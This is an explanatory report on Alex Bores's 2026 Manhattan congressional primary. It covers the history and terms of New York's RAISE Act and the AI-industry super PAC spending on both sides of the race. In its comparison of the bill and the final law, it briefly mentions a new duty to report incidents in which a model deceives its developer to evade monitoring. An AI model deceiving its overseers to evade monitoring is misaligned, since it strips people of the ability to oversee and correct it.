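# Alex Bores's 2026 Run for Congress and the AI Industry's Political Spending

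## The RAISE Act and why its sponsor became a target

Alex Bores is a computer scientist and a Democrat who has represented part of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, since 2023. He previously worked for Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. In 2026 he ran for the open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, also in Manhattan, and lost the Democratic primary of 23 June to a fellow Assemblymember, Micah Lasher, by about four points. Leading the Future, a political network funded by executives and investors in artificial intelligence (AI), spent about $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI regulation spent more than twice that supporting him. The spending on both sides stemmed from a state law that Bores had sponsored, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act,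 which puts safety and reporting duties on large developers of the most capable AI models.

Much of that money went through super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A candidate's own campaign can take only a few thousand dollars from each donor, so a handful of wealthy people acting through a super PAC can outspend a campaign with thousands of supporters. The donors had reason to spend on the June primary rather than wait for the November general election, because the 12th district votes so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary is all but certain to win the seat.

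### From introduction to signature

The Assembly bill dates from 5 March 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the matching Senate bill on 27 March. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the bill drew on SB 1047, a California measure that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation. The first version of the New York bill would also have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the final votes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Seventeen Assemblymembers joined Bores as co-sponsors, and the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists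 Lasher first among them.

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, three days after its last amendment, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. They passed it despite what City & State (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying by billionaire-backed tech companies". Within days, WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) reported, technology companies and their trade groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto while the bill's supporters urged her to sign. Gounardes and Bores later said their opponents had spent "millions", but their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gives no breakdown.

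The bill then sat for almost six months before the legislature delivered it to Hochul on 9 December. In the meantime, Leading the Future launched in August, and on 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. SB 53 gave New York an example of a law that the governor of a state with a large technology industry could accept. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, a New York Law Journal article, the lawyers Mark Berman and Gabriel Oberfield (2025) write that "vigorous negotiations" followed and considerably reduced the bill's reach. They also quote Hochul's objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

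Hochul signed the bill anyway on 19 December 2025, but she and the legislature had already agreed to replace its text. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass a second bill with agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes those amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. The replacement, Senate bill 8828, repealed the original article and put a new one in its place. Hochul signed it into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The original's start date, the ninetieth day after signing, had passed eight days earlier; the replacement moved it to 1 January 2027.

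### The bill and the law compared

The RAISE Act has two texts that differ greatly. Summaries often mix them because many were written in the weeks after the first was signed but before the second was final.

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | All developers of frontier models, with most duties falling only on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
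| Safety plan | A written protocol, published with redactions before release | A published framework on ten set topics, which the developer must then follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
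| Enforcing office | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the Attorney General suing for the main penalties |

Both texts define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also required that the computing for the final training run cost more than $100 million. It covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its output, if that computing cost more than $5 million. Senate bill 8828, as the New York State Senate published it, drops the cost test and the distillation clause and sorts developers by revenue. A start-up with high training costs and little revenue would have faced all the requirements of the first text. Under the second, it must publish a short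 report on each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but the clause on million-dollar penalties does not apply to it.

The sponsors' biggest loss was the ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." The passed bill defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban applied to large developers, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, which would have let the state contest the decision to release a model. The final law omits both provisions. It requires a developer to publish an account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and penalizes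 the developer if it fails to follow that account. In effect, each company sets its own standard, and New York has little power to punish a company for setting a lax one.

One clause can still keep a model out of New York. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the new office's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The final text penalizes developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their frameworks. It does not make them liable for cyberattacks or other destructive events enabled by their systems, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported on the day of signing that they would be.

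The final law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. Under the passed bill, the theft or escape of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, such an incident is reportable only once it has led to death or bodily injury, unless it falls into another reportable category.

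In other respects the final law is stronger than the June text. It lowers the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from 100 to more than 50. It adds a requirement to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It also adds a requirement that large developers send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

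Much of the replacement follows SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Hochul described the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The computing threshold, the $500 million revenue line and the definition of catastrophic risk all closely match California's. The reporting deadline differs, since California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. New York also added the dedicated office, the fees that pay for it and the higher fine for repeat violations. The higher fine looks like a concession to the sponsors, since Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The office may matter most over time, because it can make rules and consider further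 reporting requirements, so New York's law could diverge from California's without another vote by the legislature.

### The case against the act, and the reply

Opponents objected first to regulating models at all. Julie Samuels, who heads Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told WRVO that her organisation did not oppose state regulation but wanted rules for particular uses, such as AI in health care decisions, where a regulator can see who might be hurt and how. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with it. Faced with that uncertainty, a ban that depends on the word "unreasonable", and fines of up to $30 million, a cautious company might delay a release in New York or do its research elsewhere. Samuels feared that the bill would push development out of the state. Hochul's complaint about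 specificity shows that the worry had reached the governor's office.

The objection to conflicting state rules does not depend on the details of any one bill. A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state in practice sets the rule for all of them, including states whose voters chose otherwise. State laws can differ even when legislators mean to copy one another. Wiley's alert concluded that New York had established "another unique state standard" even after months of effort to bring the act into line with California's. If AI is a matter of national security and competition with China, as the Trump administration holds, then on this view Congress should regulate it rather than fifty state legislatures.

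Bores agreed with much of this. He told WRVO that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that "the feds are taking their time" and a federal system lets states try things in the meantime. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes argued in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that no parent would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, and that people shouldn't accept a powerful AI without basic safeguards either. Both men stressed that the duties fell on the largest companies. According to the findings at the start of the final law, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the problem is that these frameworks are uneven.

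The argument from cost is weak against the final law. A company with half a billion dollars in revenue can afford to publish a document that its competitors already publish, and the clause that created the real legal uncertainty has been removed. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally friendly to free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The argument from conflicting rules is stronger, given the different deadlines and the new office's powers. Nobody on the sponsors' side denied that Congress could do the job, but they argued that it had not, and that its most prominent attempt to act on state AI laws would have put nothing in their place.

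### The federal order and the law's position in December 2026

That attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation inside President Donald Trump's tax bill. A Senate committee softened it to a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Hochul wrote to Senate leaders opposing the House version, and Congress dropped the moratorium before the bill became law. On 11 December 2025, two days after the RAISE Act reached Hochul's desk, Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy.

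An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot by itself cancel a state law, which requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order aimed at preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and lawsuits were the most readily available means. Hochul accepted the risk of a lawsuit when she signed the RAISE Act eight days later. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she also made New York one of two states setting de facto safety rules for the country's frontier developers while Congress struggled to agree on any. Six months later, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against, and Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law.

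The dispute over the New York act has continued. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, quotes a White House official who wrote in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy", and Hochul, who called Trump's approach an abdication of responsibility. The article mentions the task force but no suit against the act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Its sponsors evidently accept duties much like New York's but want the federal government to impose them.

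Meanwhile, the state has prepared to enforce the March text. The new office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

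The timing helps explain why the industry spent money against Bores in particular. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the RAISE Act on its way to Hochul was the June version, with its ban on release and its $30 million fines. The network favours light national rules. Bores had carried a demanding state bill through both houses, and in Congress he would have had a vote on whether federal law should override bills like it. By the time Democrats in the 12th district voted, the law was much milder, and the network's advertisements focused on Palantir.

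## The campaign, the money and the result

The 12th district seat was open because Jerry Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, was retiring. In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary to replace him, according to an NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, so the early months of the campaign overlapped with the last negotiations over its text.

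Eight candidates reached the June ballot. By April, Bores, Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway led in polls, fundraising and local press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Schlossberg, a political commentator, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy. Conway is a lawyer and former Republican who became one of Donald Trump's best-known critics. He raised the most money in the race, about $6.6 million by early June, but his Republican past hurt him in a heavily Democratic district.

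Lasher represents the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had the support of the party establishment. He had worked for Nadler and Hochul, and both endorsed him, Nadler on 9 February 2026. Both stood beside him on election night, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed him and backed a super PAC that spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores, whose Assembly district is on the East Side, had more support from organised labour, including the state AFL-CIO and the city's main teachers' union. Carolyn Maloney, who represented the 12th district in Congress until 2023, also endorsed Bores. Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race.

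### The advertisements against Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for The Nation, the candidate recalls learning by phone on 16 November that an AI super PAC had pledged to spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, he writes, the network raised its pledge to at least $10 million. It never spent that much, although the figure became the usual way to describe the attack. Think Big, the affiliate that bought the advertisements, spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to *Think Big* (2026), a compilation of Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings by Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics.

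The first advertisement ran in December and attacked the RAISE Act. It was a small purchase. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) lists $118,350 for all of Think Big's independent expenditures in 2025. (Independent expenditures urge a vote for or against a candidate and are made without coordinating with any campaign.) In a statement quoted in WIRED's *Silicon Valley Is Spending Millions to Stop One of Its Own*, Leading the Future called the act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country's ability to lead in AI jobs and innovation.

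Manhattan Democrats were hard to persuade with this argument. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill. Early in 2026, Think Big changed the subject to Bores's years at Palantir and the company's contracts with federal immigration authorities. According to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the first recorded spending on the new television and digital advertisement was $326,000, nearly three times the cost of the December one.

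Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making "false and defamatory statements" about his work, but Think Big did not back down. Bores has said that he left Palantir in 2019 because of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's donors, so he was helping to fund advertisements that held the company's contracts against a former employee. In his Nation essay, Bores called the spending "in its way, a credential" and borrowed Franklin Roosevelt's line about welcoming the hatred of the rich.

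Spending against Bores grew steadily through the winter. By 14 February Think Big had spent $1,217,294 against him, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Super PACs must file these reports within two days of a large purchase, or within one day close to an election, and each report includes a running total. The reports therefore show both the timing and the amount of the spending.

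### Money on Bores's side

Bores's campaign drew heavily on the technology industry. City & State (2026) found in February that almost half of the money he had raised came from California addresses. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, supplied 17 percent of the total, slightly more than Manhattan did. City & State connects this to his career and to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it regard advanced AI as a grave danger. By 4 June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, employees of the AI developer Anthropic had given his campaign $186,000. Employees of OpenAI had given $57,500, even though their company's president was helping to fund the attack on him.

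Larger sums came through super PACs, later than the money against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats who favour AI safety rules, had spent nearly $470,000 for Bores by the end of March, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The largest donor to Dream NYC, a smaller committee that existed only to support him, was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee who gave $290,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Chris Larsen, a billionaire cryptocurrency investor, started a third super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

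By June, the fight over AI had become an issue in the race. The four leading candidates debated AI regulation early that month (Izaguirre, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, Associated Press, 2026). Bores and Lasher were close in most May polls.

Bores's supporters ultimately outspent his opponents by more than two to one, but he did not have that advantage for most of the campaign. On 10 June, Think Big reported having spent $6,471,052 against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed the same day, gives $3,904,459 in his favour. Adding the roughly $2.5 million that You Can Push Back and Dream NYC had spent by 4 June brings the two sides almost level, with thirteen days to go. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent at least $9 million more, while Think Big added about $1.7 million.

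Groups spending late in the campaign had to buy whatever advertising space was left. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, a database run by the researcher Molly White, lists Jobs and Democracy PAC's purchases from mid-June, including television time, newspaper pages, digital billboards and, for $3,330, a truck carrying a mobile billboard. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC backed by technology workers, spent an estimated $285,000 five days before the vote. Think Big was still paying for mail against Bores on 15 June.

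On the morning of the primary, a Leading the Future spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. In this race, Leading the Future acted first. It named Bores in November and advertised against him in December, and Public First, the network that includes Jobs and Democracy PAC, was formed to counter it. The spokesperson's claim fits the wider dispute better. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as arguing that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's efforts to pass state AI laws.

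### What each group spent

| Group | Amount | Position | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $8.16 million | Against Bores | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $13.1 million to $15.0 million | For Bores | Public First Action and Public First PAC |
| You Can Push Back | About $2 million | For Bores | Chris Larsen |
| Dream NYC | $0.58 million by 4 June | For Bores | Daniel Ziegler and a few other individuals |
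| Guardrails Alliance | At least $0.29 million | For Bores | Technology workers |
| Bloomberg-backed super PAC | About $10 million | For Lasher | Michael Bloomberg |

The range for Jobs and Democracy PAC reflects a disagreement between counts of the same filings. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed $15.03 million on 1 December, while NOTUS reported roughly $13 million on election night. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, gives $21.3 million for the two rival networks together, or about $13.1 million after subtracting Think Big's share. Sledge was writing in October, so late filings are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but double counting might. White's database lists four digital purchases of exactly $294,142 on 15 June and two more on 17 June. If some of those entries are the same purchase reported twice, the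 higher total is too high.

The smaller groups' figures are minimums because they come from lists that cover only part of June. This is probably why the table's rows for Bores total between $16 million and $18 million, while most published estimates are $18 million or $19 million.

Published totals for the whole race vary more widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
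|---|---|---|
| $21 million | Leading the Future, quoted by Janssen | Only spending for Bores, by five super PACs |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Leading the Future's and Public First's networks only, for and against Bores |
| $26 million | City & State, using Politico's tally | $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him, including Larsen's group |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him |
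| Over $29 million | WYSU | AI and technology groups for and against Bores |

The two $21 million figures have little in common. Leading the Future's figure is the highest estimate of what Bores's supporters spent, and it leaves out the group's own $8 million. Adding that $8 million gives NPR's total of $29 million, though NPR may have reached its number another way. None of these totals includes the money for Lasher. With Bloomberg's $10 million, outside spending comes to between $36 million and $39 million. The candidates' campaigns had spent about $12.5 million by 3 June, which brings the cost of the race to well over $40 million.

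### How the AI companies were connected

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a different kind of connection to the money spent on the race, but neither company bought an advertisement in it. Reporters often described the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, and so did Lasher in his victory speech.

OpenAI was linked to Leading the Future through individuals and investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to the group personally. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, was another founding backer, along with Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. OpenAI itself did not run the group and later distanced itself from it. Axios reported that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future gave Think Big $24.5 million over the election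 cycle, and the investor Ronald Conway gave it another $500,000. Think Big spent about a third of what it raised opposing Bores and most of the rest supporting other Democrats.

In February 2026, Anthropic, as a company, donated $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Advocacy organisations of this kind can fund super PACs and generally don't have to name their own donors. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the three super PACs tied to the group: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

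Jobs and Democracy PAC got most of its money from the nonprofit, about $15.4 million by the end of September, and about $4 million more from Public First PAC. The timing fits the late surge for Bores. Between April and June, the nonprofit sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million and Public First PAC sent $3.3 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First PAC raised $3.4 million in those months, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other Anthropic staff gave directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC, including Jan Leike, a safety researcher, who contributed $100,000.

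It is less clear whether Anthropic's corporate money reached the race. Sledge writes that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit could not go to elections, but does not distinguish the February gift from a $20 million gift that Reuters reported on 22 July. The July gift came a month after the primary, too late to pay for any of the advertising. If the February gift carried the same condition, Public First Action must have supported Bores with money from other donors. It had enough to do so. Carson said in the spring that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand, and by the end of June it said it had raised $80 million, four times Anthropic's February gift.

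Anthropic is the only donor that Public First Action has disclosed, so outsiders cannot trace the rest of its money. Such a restriction also has limited practical effect, because a nonprofit that can use restricted money for research and lobbying has more unrestricted money left for elections. The personal gifts are easier to trace. Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave to super PACs, which exist to influence elections. Public First PAC passed nearly all of what it raised that spring to the committee buying advertisements for Bores.

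### The vote

News organisations called the primary for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on 23 June. Bores told his supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI", and said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to make an example of him. Neither AI network had spent anything to support Lasher, who told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

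With 98 percent of ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39 percent of the vote, Bores 35 percent and Schlossberg 11 percent. Nina Schwalbe, a scientist who had become better known only late in the race, had 7 percent. Conway, who had raised the most money, finished fifth with 6 percent. Lasher won the general election in November and will take the seat on 3 January 2027.

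## Did the attack cost Bores the seat?

Lasher won with 41,940 votes to Bores's 37,637, out of 107,890 cast. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead, so almost any influence could have decided the race. According to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, it was still unclear the day after the vote whether the attention from AI companies had helped or hurt his chances. Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs".

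### Three explanations of the loss

The simplest explanation is that the advertising worked. Think Big outspent the groups supporting Bores for most of the campaign, and it used the money to tell Democratic voters that he had worked for a company with deportation contracts. To account for his whole margin of defeat, its advertisements needed to shift the margin by only one vote for every $1,900 spent, a modest effect for political advertising. NOTUS counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, and City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, but neither offered evidence that the advertisements had changed votes.

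Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety rules, believes nearly the opposite. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also noticed that the network did not celebrate, and took this to mean that its leaders knew they had not caused the loss. But the network may have had little to celebrate, because the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

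Eric Neyman, who had been urging people to donate to Bores since October 2025, came to a similar view during the campaign. He had expected Bores to say little about AI, because few voters cared about it. But once Leading the Future made Bores its main target, Bores talked about AI constantly, and national news outlets profiled him as the candidate AI billionaires were spending money to stop. Few first-time House candidates get that kind of coverage. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), an article reposted from The Verge, also describes his popularity surging after the attack began. The attack also brought him money. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how Bores became a national symbol of the underdog before another wing of Silicon Valley "rode to Bores' rescue".

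Neyman put Bores's chance of winning at 20 percent in October 2025 and 30 percent in April 2026. The prediction-market estimate was also 30 percent in April and later rose to 41 percent. Neyman attributed his change to several small updates, but he thought the attack had raised Bores's chances. His forecasts should be treated with caution because he supported Bores and was asking readers for money, although both forecasts had Bores more likely to lose than win. A forecaster's change of mind is also weak evidence about causes, because it mostly reflects what the forecaster already believes about them.

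The remaining explanation is that AI money mattered little on either side and Lasher won for ordinary reasons. Nadler, the retiring congressman, and the governor both endorsed him, and Bloomberg's super PAC spent more for him than Think Big spent against Bores. He also inherited Nadler's voters on the West Side, who had decided the 2022 primary for Nadler when redistricting forced him to run against Maloney. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to beat Bores, and in April both Neyman and the markets had Lasher as the favourite.

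### What the polls show

Eight pollsters published polls of the race. Only the headline figures matter here for four of them: Schoen Cooperman Research, Public Policy Polling, Honan Strategy Group and Tavern Research. The others were GQR, Hart Research, Emerson College and the Siena College Research Institute, whose survey for AARP, an organisation for people over 50, covered only voters of that age. George Conway's campaign commissioned the first GQR poll, according to City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026). *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* attributes a late-February poll to Dream NYC, the committee set up to support Bores. That poll's figures match Public Policy Polling's.

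| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Sponsor, where known | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | – | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | – | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Dream NYC | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
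| 9–13 March | Hart Research | – | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan | – | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | – | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | – | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | – | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, with other candidates |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| Released 11 June | Siena | AARP New York | 416, aged 50 and over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 21% |

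No poll in the table predates the attack, so none can confirm Calvin's claim. The earliest, which has Bores in single digits, began eleven weeks after Leading the Future named him as a target and about two months after the first advertisement. The claim may still be true, since a little-known Assemblymember would probably have polled lower in the autumn. But Lasher was also in single digits in both February polls by Schoen Cooperman. As voters learned who the two Assemblymembers were, Bores rose from 9 percent to 35, and Lasher, whom no AI company attacked, rose slightly more, from 8 percent to 39.

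The late-February polls also differed widely by pollster. In the same week, GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) put Bores at 11 percent, while the poll for his own supporters put him at 20. An apparent surge between the GQR poll and a later poll from another firm might therefore reflect only a difference in method.

From March to May, Bores's support barely moved. He had between 19 and 21 percent in every poll except GQR's second one, which left fewer voters undecided. Think Big's spending against him roughly doubled between mid-February and April, to about $2.5 million, and kept growing. If the attack steadily lowered or raised his support, the effect was too small for these polls to detect. Comparing the two Hart polls avoids the differences between firms. Bores gained two points between them and Lasher six, though each poll had a margin of error of about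 five points.

Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), conducted in March, provides the best evidence that the advertisements had reached people. Twenty percent of likely voters had recently heard mostly negative things about Bores, 14 percent mostly positive things and 7 percent a mixture. More than half had heard nothing. Hart asked this only about Bores, so whoever paid for the poll evidently had a particular interest in him. Bores and Lasher were each viewed favourably by 37 percent of voters, but 17 percent viewed Bores unfavourably, compared with 6 percent for Lasher.

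That gap is what one would expect if the Palantir advertisements were hurting Bores. The same survey also supports Calvin and Neyman, because more voters knew Bores than knew Lasher, and Bores led Lasher by 38 percent to 24 among those familiar with all four main candidates. Those voters were presumably the ones following the race most closely, and were probably few. Schlossberg and Conway, both better known than Bores, had higher negative ratings even though Leading the Future did not target them, so some of the dislike of Bores may have come from being well known.

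Most of the money on both sides came after the May polls. Between Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) and the vote, Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17. The gap between them therefore stayed roughly the same through the last five weeks of advertising, including the late surge in ads for Bores.

### Where Lasher's votes came from

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected. Bores won Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards, areas with younger voters. Bores represents part of the Upper East Side in the Assembly, and Maloney, who endorsed him, had represented it in Congress for decades, but Lasher won many precincts there that observers had expected Bores to win.

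Loyalty to the local Assemblymember would explain Lasher's lead on the West Side but not his strength on the East Side, which Bores represents. The Palantir advertisements could have persuaded voters there to choose Lasher, but so could Bloomberg's money or the endorsements of Nadler and Hochul.

Age may partly explain the result. In AARP's *2026 Midterm Election Poll New York CD12 Annotated Questionnaire* (2026), Lasher led Bores by 11 points among likely voters aged 50 and over, a group that made up 62 percent of Hart's sample in March. An 11-point lead among 62 percent of voters amounts to nearly seven points across the whole electorate, more than Lasher's final margin. Older voters are the natural audience for television advertising and mail, which is consistent with the attack having worked, but they are also the voters most likely to have been choosing Nadler for thirty years. In May,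 Emerson found that both candidates drew support across age groups, but that men preferred Bores by 27 percent to 19 and women preferred Lasher by 24 percent to 15.

### What the missing votes would have cost

In April, Neyman guessed that an extra $3,500 given to Bores's campaign, the most one person could give for the primary, would produce about five more votes, or one vote per $700. At that rate, the 4,303 votes by which Bores lost would have cost $3.0 million, or about 860 maximum donations. Outside groups spent five or six times that much supporting him, between $16 million and $19 million depending on the count.

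Neyman's rate cannot apply to the super PACs' money. It would mean that their spending won at least 22,900 votes, or over 60 percent of Bores's total. One reason is diminishing returns, since a voter who has already seen many advertisements about Bores learns little from another. Neyman had already cut his own estimate from twelve votes to five between October and April, because Bores had raised more than he expected and outside groups were spending far more. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent at least $9 million in the final two weeks, when most voters in the district must have seen plenty of advertising already.

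Super PACs also pay more for the same airtime, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a television station's lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary. Neyman also estimated the effect of a small extra gift with everyone else's spending held fixed, but Think Big and Bloomberg's super PAC together spent about $18 million on the other side, so much of the money for Bores may have only offset theirs.

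At $700 a vote, Think Big's spending would have taken about 11,700 votes from Bores, and Bloomberg's would have won Lasher about 14,300. Each figure is several times the margin, so the rate could be used to credit either donor with the result and does little to settle the question.

### Whether the supporting money hurt him

Some of the money spent in support of Bores may have hurt him. Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, has argued that tech money on either side became a liability. Bores presented himself as the candidate tech billionaires wanted to stop, but by June the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and groups linked to Anthropic were paying for most of the advertising in his favour. Lasher and Schlossberg both attacked him over it, warning that he would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. Brown and colleagues report that Larsen was also an Anthropic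 investor. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic".

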